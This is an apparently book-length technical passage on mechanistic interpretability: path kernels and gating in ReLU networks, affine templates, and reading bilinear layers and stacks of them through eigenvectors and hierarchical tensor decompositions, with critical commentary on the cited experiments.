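The inner product of the input tensors of two inputs x and x′ measures how similar the network's paths are for the two. By the identity for rank-one tensors, it equals

K(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ × ⟨g₁(x), g₁(x′)⟩ × … × ⟨g_{d−1}(x), g_{d−1}(x′)⟩.

This is the path kernel. Each gate overlap ⟨g_l(x), g_l(x′)⟩ is the number of units in layer l that are on for both inputs. The product of these overlaps is the number of paths from any one input entry that are active for both inputs. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the small network, ⟨x, x′⟩ is 4 and one hidden unit is on for both, so K = 4.

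Lakshminarayanan and Singh originally wrote the kernel using the number of shared paths. In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* (2021), they pointed out that this number is a product over layers, which shows what depth contributes. Suppose that in each of four hidden layers, two inputs turn on the same number of units and share 90% of them. The product is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its value for identical gates. Putting all the gates into one long vector would give a sum of overlaps, which would still be 90% of its value for identical gates.

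The kernel K also describes training in an idealised case where a separate network supplies fixed gates and each weight starts at +σ or −σ at random. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved in 2020 that, in this case, the neural tangent kernel approaches dσ^(2(d−1)) K(x, x′) as the width goes to infinity. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs, and earlier work had shown that it governs the training of very wide networks. The factor dσ^(2(d−1)) arises because each path has d weights, and the derivative of the path's value with respect to any one of them is the product of the other d − 1, which is ±σ^(d−1). In this limit, training the weights amounts to predicting from the training examples with K as the measure of similarity. An ordinary ReLU network differs because the same weights produce both the gates and the path values.

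### Experiments with frozen and copied gates

To find out how much the gates matter in networks of normal width, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks of the same shape. A gating network receives the input and computes gates. A weight network uses those gates in place of its own and produces the output. The gating network can be random and frozen, trained together with the weight network, or copied from a trained ReLU network and then frozen. In each case, the weight network starts from random weights and trains on the usual data. The test accuracies with the Adam optimiser were:

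| Network and data | Random gates, frozen | Gates trained alongside | Gates copied, frozen | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.02% | 98.22% | 97.82% | 98.14% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.86% | 69.45% | 71.40% | 72.43% |
| Convolutional with global average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.09% | 77.12% | 79.68% | 80.32% |

Copied gates recover nearly all of the accuracy, and random gates lose 13 percentage points in the last row. The comparable kernel method for infinitely wide networks, in which the gates barely change during training, reaches 77.43%. In a test with gates copied from six stages of one training run, accuracy rose from 72% with gates from epoch 10 to 79.43% with gates from epoch 60. The path kernel also became steadily better aligned with the labels during training, as measured on 200 images of the digits 4 and 7.

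Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that a trained network stores almost all of its useful information in the gates. The experiment supports the narrower claim that learned gates are sufficient features for a second network trained on all the labels. Computing the copied gates still requires all the trained weights of the original ReLU network up to the last hidden layer, so the experiment shifts the difficulty of interpretation to that network without reducing it. The accuracies average the best test accuracy from each of five runs, so they are somewhat optimistic, though probably in every column.

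The product form of the path kernel suggests a stranger test. Reordering the layers' gates does not change a product, and replacing the weight network's input with a constant removes only the factor ⟨x, x′⟩. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, tried both. They gave the weight network an input of all ones, so that it learned about the image only through the gates, and they also applied the gates to its layers in the wrong order:

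| Network and data | Ordinary | Copied gates | Constant input | Constant input, shuffled gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

For the two smaller networks, the last column is the average over all 23 wrong orders of the four layers. In each case, the weight network was trained with the gates already shuffled. Shuffling the gates after training would be a much harsher test.

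Lakshminarayanan and colleagues infer that the hidden activations of the weight network are not worth interpreting, which seems right for a network that receives its gates from outside. But in an ordinary ReLU network, the hidden activations determine the next layer's gates, so the result does not show that those activations are meaningless.

The same paper extends the path kernel to networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a block of layers. With b such connections, the network contains 2^b smaller networks, one for each choice of blocks to pass through, and its kernel is the sum of their kernels. This fits an earlier finding by Veit and colleagues that removing a single layer from a trained ResNet hardly affects its accuracy, whereas removing one from a VGG network greatly reduces it.

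### Gates from linear functions

If the gates carry most of the information, a simpler gating network would make the whole model easier to describe. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues remove the ReLUs from it. Each gate then tests whether a single linear function of the input is positive, and one can display the weights of that function as an image, as with a linear classifier. For VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, the test accuracies were:

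| Version of VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely linear | 37.8% | 15.4% |
| Linear gating network | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Linear gating network plus maximum pooling | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 73.4% |

Linear tests in the gates account for much of the gap between a linear model and a deep network. The version with max pooling comes closest to the ordinary network, but its gates no longer each depend on just one linear function.

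Lakshminarayanan and Singh's 2021 version of these experiments used soft gates in training, which take values between 0 and 1, because a hard gate has no useful gradient. The path formula also holds for soft gates, since deriving it doesn't require the gates to be 0 or 1.

With hard gates and a constant input, the score would change only when a gate switches. Its gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based explanations would be uninformative, and any explanation of the classifier would have to describe combinations of gates. The authors call the model interpretable because of its form, but their accuracy results do not show whether a person can learn anything from thousands of linear tests that act together through V.

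### One affine template per region

One can also attach the gates to V first and leave the input for last. For a given x, this turns V^c into a single vector

a_c(x) = V^c with the gate vectors g₁(x), …, g_{d−1}(x) attached to all modes but the first,

and the score is ⟨a_c(x), x⟩. All inputs with the same gates form a region and share this vector. With biases, the score in each region also has a constant, which makes it an affine function of the input. The small network has four regions:

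| Gates | Region | Score | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 3x₁ − x₂ | (3, −1) |
| (0, 1) | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (2, −2) |
| (0, 0) | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk developed this view in their 2018 spline theory of deep networks. Within a region, the classifier compares the input with one template per class, as a linear classifier does. Lakshminarayanan and Singh say the theory shows that ReLU networks match templates hierarchically and greedily, since each layer fixes its part of the choice of template before the next layer is applied.

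The template view and the path view describe the same function. Templates are easier to read because each is only as large as the input, but there can be an enormous number of them, and a list of templates doesn't show how they are related. The path tensor does. For example, crossing the line x₁ = x₂ in the upper part of the table switches the first hidden unit, and the template changes by (3, −1) − (1, 1) = (2, −2), which is that unit's column of V. In a deeper network, switching one unit can change gates in later layers only at further boundaries, so at a typical boundary the template still changes by the sum of the active paths through one unit.

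*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, including Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) uses the regions to look for features in trained networks. It assigns each region a centroid, the sum of the gradients of all outputs. For a network with one output, this is the affine template. The centroid can be computed for any part of a network, such as a few consecutive layers, and it is also defined for smooth networks like transformers, where the affine description is only approximate. The hypothesis is that the features a network uses correspond to linear directions among its centroids. The more common hypothesis is that they correspond to linear directions among the activations, but activations can contain information that later layers ignore.

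In one experiment, they coloured the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST with ten colours, varied how strongly the colours correlated with the labels, and trained a network on each version. They then trained simple linear classifiers, called linear probes, to read the colour from either the activations or the centroids. They report that a colour feature the network does not use is less likely to show up in the centroids than in the activations. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the centroids of images with two different textures separated along different directions. They also averaged the centroids of many slightly altered copies of one image to map the pixels that matter for it, much as older gradient methods do.

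However, a sum over outputs is a questionable summary of a classifier. If the two scores of a binary classifier are s and −s, the gradients cancel and the centroid is zero for every input, whatever s is. Adding the same function to every class score changes the centroids but not the predictions. Centroids of hidden layers avoid this problem, although they still weight all units in the layer equally. A collection of centroids can show patterns across many inputs, but it describes only the regions that the chosen inputs fall in.

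### Why a larger tensor does not help

No finite weight tensor, however large, can absorb the gates exactly and leave only copies of the input on the other side of the inner product. If s(x) were the inner product of a fixed tensor with n copies of x and a constant, it would be a polynomial in x. But the score of a ReLU network is affine within each region, and a polynomial that is affine on an open region is the same affine function everywhere. The whole network would then have to be affine, and the small network above is not.

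In a product-pooling network, the input tensor can also depend on trained weights through the feature functions, but these are M functions of a single patch, and later layers don't affect them. In a ReLU network, the gates of the fourth hidden layer depend on all four weight matrices up to that point, and the same matrices appear in V. We therefore can't expect an interpretation of V with the gates held fixed to apply to other inputs. For any given input, the path formula is exact and explains how the score arises from active paths. As a global description, it requires both V and a rule for the gates that is as complicated as the network itself.

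The obstacle is the step function, which turns a number into 0 or 1. In a network with one hidden layer and linear gates, each unit multiplies one linear function of the input by the step function of another. Multiplying the two linear functions directly, without the step function, gives a bilinear layer, whose weight tensor is the same for all inputs.

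## Reading one bilinear layer through its eigenvectors

A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) proposed building language models from such layers so that people could analyse them mathematically. He pointed out that the layer's output is a sum of interactions between pairs of input features, which one can study separately. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) turned this proposal into a method that breaks each class score down into squared inner products between the input and a set of eigenvectors.

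### From two linear maps to a sum of squares

Let w_a be row a of W and w′_a row a of V. Hidden unit a outputs

g_a(x) = ⟨w_a, x⟩⟨w′_a, x⟩ = Σ B(a, i, j) x_i x_j, with B(a, i, j) = W(a, i) V(a, j).

B is the bilinear tensor. It has order three, with one mode for the hidden units and two for the input. A linear output layer with weights P(c, a) adds up the units for each class, so the score of class c is

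s_c(x) = Σ_a P(c, a) g_a(x) = xᵀQ_c x, with Q_c = Σ_a P(c, a) w_a w′_aᵀ.

Q_c is the interaction matrix of class c, and its entry (i, j) is the weight of the product x_i x_j. Q_c is also the class tensor, since xᵀQ_c x = ⟨Q_c, x ⊗ x⟩. Stacking the matrices of all classes gives the weight tensor, whose entries are Σ_a P(c, a) W(a, i) V(a, j). This sum is a CP decomposition with factors P, W and V and one term per hidden unit.

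As in the two-pixel example, the antisymmetric part of Q_c contributes nothing, so from here on Q_c stands for the symmetric part. A real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors v_i of length 1 at right angles to one another. Hence

Q_c = Σ λ_i v_i v_iᵀ and s_c(x) = Σ λ_i ⟨v_i, x⟩².

For 784 pixels, Q_c has 307,720 distinct entries and can couple every pair of pixels. In the second formula, each term depends only on how well the input matches a single pattern, the eigenvector v_i. The classifier predicts the class with the largest weighted sum of squared matches.

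The two-pixel matrix ½[[0, 1], [1, 0]] has the eigenvalue ½ for (1, 1)/√2 and −½ for (1, −1)/√2, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

For pixels of ±1, the first square adds 1 if the pixels agree, and the second subtracts 1 if they differ. Each contributes 0 otherwise. In general, a term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the score of its class, and a term with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.

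The sign of an eigenvector has no meaning, because v_i and −v_i give the same square. If a picture of v_i shows positive weights in blue and negative weights in red, swapping the colours doesn't change the classifier. An input that covers only the blue or only the red area gives a large square, while an input that covers both gives a small one because the two parts cancel before squaring. With pixels of 0 and 1, the term for (1, −1)/√2 is ½(x₁ − x₂)², which acts as an exclusive-or because it is ½ if exactly one pixel is on and 0 otherwise.

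A layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, and doubling the brightness of an image multiplies every score by four, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Biases b and c add linear terms and a constant, since (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c. As before, appending a constant 1 to the input puts these terms in the same matrix. Pearce and colleagues mostly left biases out because this did not harm accuracy.

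Dropping terms changes a score by at most the largest dropped |λ_i| times ‖x‖². Keeping the terms with the largest |λ_i| also gives the matrix of a given rank closest to Q_c. But predictions depend only on the differences between the matrices Q_c, so adding the same matrix to every Q_c can change all the eigenvectors without changing any prediction. It is therefore safer to explain why a classifier scores one class higher than another by decomposing the difference between their matrices.

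### Three ways to start

How to read the tensor depends on which of the layer's input and output directions already have a known meaning. Pearce and colleagues distinguish three cases.

If both input and output features are known, one can rewrite the tensor in terms of them. Each entry then measures how strongly two input features together produce an output feature. When few features are active at a time, only their entries contribute, so one can study a small part of the tensor.

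If only the outputs are known, as with the classes of an image classifier, one picks an output direction u, sums the tensor's slices, weighted by the entries of u, to get a matrix Q, and computes the eigenvectors of Q. These eigenvectors give the input patterns, which don't have to be specified beforehand. Most of the experiments below use this method.

If neither is known, a higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey suggested in 2023, finds important output directions as well. The simplest version rearranges the tensor into a matrix, with outputs as rows and all pairs of inputs as columns, and computes its singular value decomposition. Each singular value comes with an output direction and an interaction matrix, which again has eigenvectors. In a model of handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from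 digits with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions clearly easier to interpret than the ten digits, but they expect the approach to be more useful when there are many classes.

### Digits and clothes

Each image classifier consists of a linear map from the pixels to a hidden vector, one bilinear layer, and a linear output layer. Pearce and colleagues display an eigenvector by translating it back into pixels with the weights of the first map.

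On MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of each digit showed either a typical example of the digit or a stroke specific to it. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were noticeably different from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but generally matched strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors picked out edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

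Negative terms sometimes decide the prediction. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 less than the scores for 6 and 8. A positive eigenvector can also be misleading on its own. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of this work, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector of the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which probably cancelled the response to 4s.

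The pictures were clean only with suitable training. Models trained without regularisation put large weights on rarely active pixels near the border, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images removed these weights and made the patterns more digit-like. Dropout had little effect. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels produced separate eigenvectors for the same pattern at different positions. The main text of the later paper says that the spectrum has lower rank when the noise is stronger, but the measurements in its appendix show that the number of important eigenvalues rises with noise and falls with weight decay.

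In the earlier paper, adding noise between the layers raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding both noise and weight decay gave about the same accuracy as training without noise or weight decay. Two models can therefore classify equally well when only one has legible eigenvectors.

The patterns were fairly stable across five training runs of the same architecture. A digit's top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, with higher values for larger models. In the earlier paper, models with 300 hidden dimensions had best matches of around 0.9 for about the top five eigenvectors per digit. A 30-dimension model matched the top eigenvectors of a 300-dimension model at only 0.5 to 0.6, although patterns with that similarity can still look alike.

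A few eigenvectors were also enough for good predictions. Pearce and colleagues found that keeping ten per digit, counting those with positive and negative eigenvalues together, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and that the drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. Ten per digit reduces the classifier to 100 pictures and 100 eigenvalues. The later paper reports a drop of only 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors. Adding patterns computed from the eigenvectors to test images also changed predictions more than adding shuffled versions did, which is causal evidence that the classifier depends on the eigenvectors.

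### A task with a known answer

An interpretation can be wrong even when the picture is easy to read, so Pearce and colleagues ran a stricter test, using a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Casper had trained a network to sort MNIST images into two groups by a secret rule, and others had to find the rule. An image was labelled "true" if it had a high cosine similarity either to one particular image of a 1 or to that image's photographic negative. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already found the rule by combining methods and using the original dataset and a hint.

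The eigenvector method does not apply to Casper's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task. They decomposed the difference between its two scores and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target image. Two smaller terms seemed to sharpen the boundary for the training images and disappeared with more regularisation. They did not need the dataset or the hint to find the rule. The model needed biases because the task depends on a threshold.

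The test is cleaner than judging pictures by eye, but the rule suits the method unusually well. If the entries of v add up to zero, the match of v with the negative of an image is minus its match with the image, so both matches have the same square. A single squared match can therefore express nearly the whole rule. The experiment also did not establish how Casper's network computed the rule, since it recovered the rule from a new network.

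### Negation in a small language model

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's vector separately. Pearce and colleagues trained transformers with bilinear MLP layers. They trained the smallest, which had six layers and about 33 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

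The inner layers of such a model have no classes to supply output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. People can often interpret such a direction by looking at the text that activates it.

The main example is a pair of output features in layer 4 that point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both activate on words like "not" and "never", but one makes positive words such as "good" more likely and the other negative words such as "bad". For the first feature, the interaction matrix strongly links negation features to input features that favour negative words, while neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature therefore needs both kinds of input, like a logical "and", and it shifts the prediction from a negative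 word to a positive one.

This is nearly the two-pixel score. If n is the strength of the negation and s the strength of the negative sentiment, the output contains the product ns, which equals ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)². So we would expect two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign, and the two largest in magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding negation strengthens the positive one. Together, the two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 at large values. Pearce and colleagues state that they cherry-picked this circuit.

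They also checked how well a few eigenvectors approximate output features. Besides the TinyStories model, they used models with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text, and took a layer about two thirds of the way through each. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained by a linear fit, so these approximations capture the main trend but don't reproduce the layer. Inactive features generally had lower correlations.

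The result also depends on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

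The error hardly changed while the correlation more than tripled. Longer training may find directions that the layer computes with, which would make the correlation a useful test of autoencoders. But the increase also means that low rank depends partly on the chosen output directions. The method also no longer works from the weights alone, because the autoencoders learn from activations on text.

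### Legible digits may flatter the method

A recognisable eigenvector is weak evidence that the decomposition has found the right parts, because MNIST digits are centred and easy to recognise even when blurred. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, obtained a recognisable 3 even from a linear approximation to a ReLU network. Pearce and colleagues raised a related problem in the earlier paper. They expected that if each digit occupied only one quadrant of the image, a single eigenvector would combine unrelated patterns from all four.

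Their first language experiments showed some of this mixing. In a one-layer model, the eigenvectors for the word "swim" mostly reflected grammar that applies to any verb, so they subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals, and a negative one to water people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. But the top positive eigenvector combined phrases like "love to" with putting on clothes, probably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

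Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the method to a convolutional network with bilinear layers, which they trained to steer a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. One of the eigenvalues behind its choice of action was much larger than the rest, though the rest did not fall off quickly. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still solved nearly all mazes. For a direction that helped to encode the position of the cheese, the top positive eigenvector responded to many patterns, though most strongly to the cheese, and the top negative one suppressed the other patterns, so the two worked as a cheese detector only when combined.

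Oozeer and colleagues also report that keeping two eigenvectors per channel in every convolutional layer preserved the agent's full performance. Algebra guarantees this result. A single channel multiplies two linear functions ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨w′, x⟩, so its symmetric matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(⟨w, w′⟩ ± ‖w‖‖w′‖), and keeping their eigenvectors leaves the channel unchanged. The action experiment is better evidence because each action combines many such products.

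### Eigenvectors have to be orthogonal

The patterns that matter for a class need not be at right angles, so the eigenvectors may not match them. Suppose a score is the sum of the input's squared inner products with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Its matrix is [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 and eigenvectors along a + b and a − b. The decomposition is exact, but it shows a blend of the two patterns and their difference. If a and b were two slants of the digit 1, the second eigenvector would show one slant in blue and the other in red. Pearce and colleagues found this kind of eigenvector for the digit 1.

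Because the image models begin with a linear map, eigenvectors that are orthogonal in the hidden space need not give orthogonal patterns in pixel space. Stretching the hidden space and undoing the stretch in W and V also leaves every score unchanged but generally changes the eigenvectors. Decomposing the matrix in pixel space avoids this ambiguity, though the patterns still have to be orthogonal there.

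Pearce and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, especially for matrices with many large eigenvalues, and suggest learning a longer, sparse list of patterns from the tensor instead. Later work suggests reading groups of directions together. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) decomposes language-model activations into quadratic features and finds that many of them need several directions. The individual directions varied between training runs, but the subspace they span was consistent. These autoencoders describe the language model's activations, not its weights, so the finding is only indirect support for the same caution about eigenvectors.

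Orthogonality could also be an advantage. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyse gradient flow when the loss is the squared distance between Q and a target matrix. If Q already lines up with the singular vectors of the target, the strength of each component changes independently of the others, so one could remove a component without disturbing the rest. They report that bilinear networks recovered the structure of algebraic tasks such as addition modulo 97, but networks with pointwise nonlinearities did not. However, the derivation assumes the alignment, and ordinary training fits labels rather than a target matrix. The tasks also have a known multiplicative structure that photographs and text may lack.

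### Models that are not bilinear

Few models in use have bilinear layers. Modern language models mostly have gated layers of the form (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), which have no exact tensor of this kind because σ is nonlinear. Pearce and colleagues converted a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters to a bilinear one by fine-tuning, with some increase in loss, so *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that one has to train a bilinear model from scratch.

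Another option is a σ that stays close to linear. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose one that grows more slowly as its input gets larger. On Fashion-MNIST, their network reached 86.2% accuracy, against 84.6% for a bilinear network and 86.8% for the best alternative. On MNIST, all the networks were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The most important eigenvectors computed from their network's weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. However, these eigenvectors describe the bilinear layer with the same weights, not the function the network computes. With their settings, σ turns an input of 4 into about 1.3, so the sum of squares can be far from the true score on inputs with large activations.

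Belrose and Rigg leave the trained network as it is and approximate it with a quadratic polynomial, whose coefficients again form a symmetric matrix for each class. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs on synthetic images, drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the digits. The top eigenvector for the digit 3 was clearest in the middle of a long training run and developed artefacts later, when the network had started to overfit.

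The eigenvectors in this case describe an approximation that is good on average over a chosen distribution, so they lose the bilinear layer's attractive guarantee that the formula holds for every input. The approximation is also hard to compute. For MNIST, an exact least-squares fit to the mixture would involve a matrix with about 95 billion entries, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler distribution and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent. They consider degree two the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of inputs. Two bilinear layers in a row already produce a polynomial of degree four, and a tensor of order four generally cannot be split into orthogonal patterns as a symmetric matrix can.

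## Reading a stack of bilinear layers as one tensor

Eigenvectors are no longer available once bilinear layers are stacked, but singular values are. A stack has internal indices, where one layer passes its outputs to the next, and cutting the tensor at one of these indices turns it into a matrix, which has singular values. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) finds them for every internal index of a trained network without building the full tensor, then removes the directions that contribute least to the tensor.

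### Two layers written out

Let x be the input with a constant 1 appended, and let A and B be the two weight matrices of the first layer. Its hidden unit p computes

z_p = Σ F(p, i, j) x_i x_j, with F(p, i, j) = ½[A(p, i)B(p, j) + B(p, i)A(p, j)].

F is the symmetric form of the layer's tensor. The second layer and the output layer together give each class c an interaction matrix Q_c over the hidden units, so the score is Σ Q_c(p, q) z_p z_q. Substituting the formula for z gives

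T_c(i, j, k, l) = Σ Q_c(p, q) F(p, i, j) F(q, k, l) and s_c(x) = ⟨T_c, x ⊗ x ⊗ x ⊗ x⟩.

The predicted class is the c with the highest s_c(x). As a diagram, T_c with its four inputs is a tree:

```
          Q_c
        p/   \q
        F     F
      i/ \j k/ \l
      x   x x   x
```

This is a hierarchical Tucker decomposition, like that of a network with pairwise product pooling, except that every leaf receives the same x instead of its own patch. The two branches have identical weights because they are the same layer drawn twice. Each additional layer doubles the number of leaves, so a network with L layers gives a tree with 2^L leaves but only L different layer tensors, and the score is a polynomial of degree up to 2^L.

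For greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, x has 1,025 entries. With two layers, each class tensor T_c has about 1.1 trillion entries. A network that first maps x to 256 numbers and then applies two bilinear layers of width 256 stores about 527,000 weights for all ten classes. A third layer adds about 131,000 weights and increases each class tensor to about 10²⁴ entries.

### Copying the input

Dooms and colleagues call their architecture a χ-net, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network". It consists of a linear embedding, L bilinear layers and a linear output layer. They split each bilinear layer into a cloning step, which turns a vector z into z ⊗ z, and a linear map from z ⊗ z to the next hidden vector.

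Cloning is the only nonlinear step, since doubling z makes z ⊗ z four times as large, and all the trained weights belong to linear maps. One can therefore move the copying down to the input by computing z separately from each copy of x, instead of computing it once and copying the result. Everything above the copied inputs is then a tree of linear maps, which physicists and numerical analysts already have algorithms for. Running the network this way would repeat computation, so a χ-net still runs as an ordinary layered network and the tree is used only for analysis.

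The constant in x again supplies the terms of lower degree, on which many real problems depend.

Repeated multiplication also makes training unstable. Without constants, doubling the input multiplies the output of three layers by 256 and that of ten layers by 2¹⁰²⁴. The unfinished tutorial by CompInterp, the project through which Dooms, Gauderis and others present this work, recommends dividing each activation vector by its own length. In a stack without constants, this multiplies all class scores by the same positive number, so the prediction doesn't change. But if the layers add constants after the division, the scores are no longer polynomials, and one tensor can no longer represent the stack exactly. For their image models, Dooms and colleagues instead divided by an average length, which they could absorb into the weights after training. According to the tutorial, such averages are inadequate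 when lengths vary a lot between inputs.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

One can change the basis between two layers without changing a score, just as one can on the shared index of a tensor train, so the size of a hidden unit's weights indicates little about its importance. The algorithm, called ODT after its three steps, first chooses coordinates in which size is meaningful. It adapts the hierarchical singular value decomposition, a standard method for tree-shaped tensor networks.

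**Orthogonalisation** works from the input upwards. It treats F as a matrix, with hidden units on the rows and pairs of inputs on the columns, and factors it as F = RF′, where the rows of F′ are orthonormal. F′ becomes the new layer, and R moves into both inputs of the layer above. Repeating this for every layer collects everything that is not orthogonal in the output matrix U. Each hidden direction then represents a tensor of norm 1 over copies of the input, and the tensors for different directions in the same layer are orthogonal. The norm of the whole weight tensor equals the norm of U.

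**Diagonalisation** works from the output downwards. Cut the tree at one copy of an internal index, and let C_p be the rest of the network when that index has the value p. The Gram matrix of the index has the entries G(p, p′) = ⟨C_p, C_p′⟩. C_p is enormous, because it still contains all the other copies of the input, but the subtrees below the remaining cuts are orthonormal and drop out of the inner product. What is left is a short recursion:

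G_top = UᵀU

G(p, p′) = Σ F′(m, p, q) G_above(m, m′) F′(m′, p′, q), summed over m, m′ and q.

Here F′ is the layer directly above the index. Because F′ is symmetric in its two inputs, every copy of an index in the tree has the same Gram matrix G, so one calculation per layer is enough. The eigenvectors of G are the singular directions of the whole weight tensor at that index. The singular values are the square roots of G's eigenvalues, as *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) states for the general method, but Dooms and colleagues call the eigenvalues themselves singular values.

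**Truncation** keeps the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies them into the layers on either side. The index then takes r values instead of h, the original width. If r = h, the scores do not change.

### Why layers need ranking together

A network with two inputs and no constants shows what a separate SVD of each layer misses. Let its first layer compute

p = √2 x₁x₂ and q = (x₁² − x₂²)/√2.

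Let its second layer square both, and let the score be p² + 0.01q².

The symmetric matrices of p and q are orthogonal and have norm 1, so an SVD of the first layer gives two singular values of 1. The second layer treats p and q alike, so its SVD also gives two equal values. Neither SVD gives a reason to drop p or q. The Gram matrix of the index between the layers also includes the output weights, which make q's contribution very small. This matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0.0001]], so the singular values for the whole network are 1 and 0.01.

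An SVD of one layer alone can also make the opposite error, removing a direction that the layer produces with tiny weights but later layers amplify. A direction's importance can depend on weights many layers away, and the Gram matrix carries that information down from the output.

### The error bound

Truncating one index removes a part of the tensor whose squared norm is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, and no other truncation to the same rank removes less. This is a general property of the SVD, which *Algorithms for tensor network renormalization* (2015) uses in the same way. The unfolded tree has 2^(L+1) − 1 internal indices, counting every copy. Truncating them one after another splits the total error into perpendicular pieces, each no larger than the part removed by that truncation alone. If every index satisfies

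sum of squared discarded singular values ≤ ε² ‖T‖² / (2^(L+1) − 1),

where T is the weight tensor, the truncated tensor T′ therefore satisfies ‖T − T′‖ ≤ ε‖T‖.

The paper prints a different condition, which uses the squared Frobenius norm of the Gram matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix are the squared singular values, so its squared norm sums their fourth powers, which makes the condition too weak. Suppose one singular value is 1 and a hundred others are 0.1. The hundred small values account for half of the tensor's squared norm but only about 1% of the sum of fourth powers. Using the trace of the Gram matrix instead gives the correct bound.

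For three layers the tree has 15 internal indices, so to guarantee a relative error of at most 1%, each index can lose only one part in 150,000 of the squared norm. This allowance halves with each further layer. At 44 layers, the depth of the largest polynomial network mentioned earlier, it would be smaller than 64-bit arithmetic can resolve. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee is practical only for shallow stacks.

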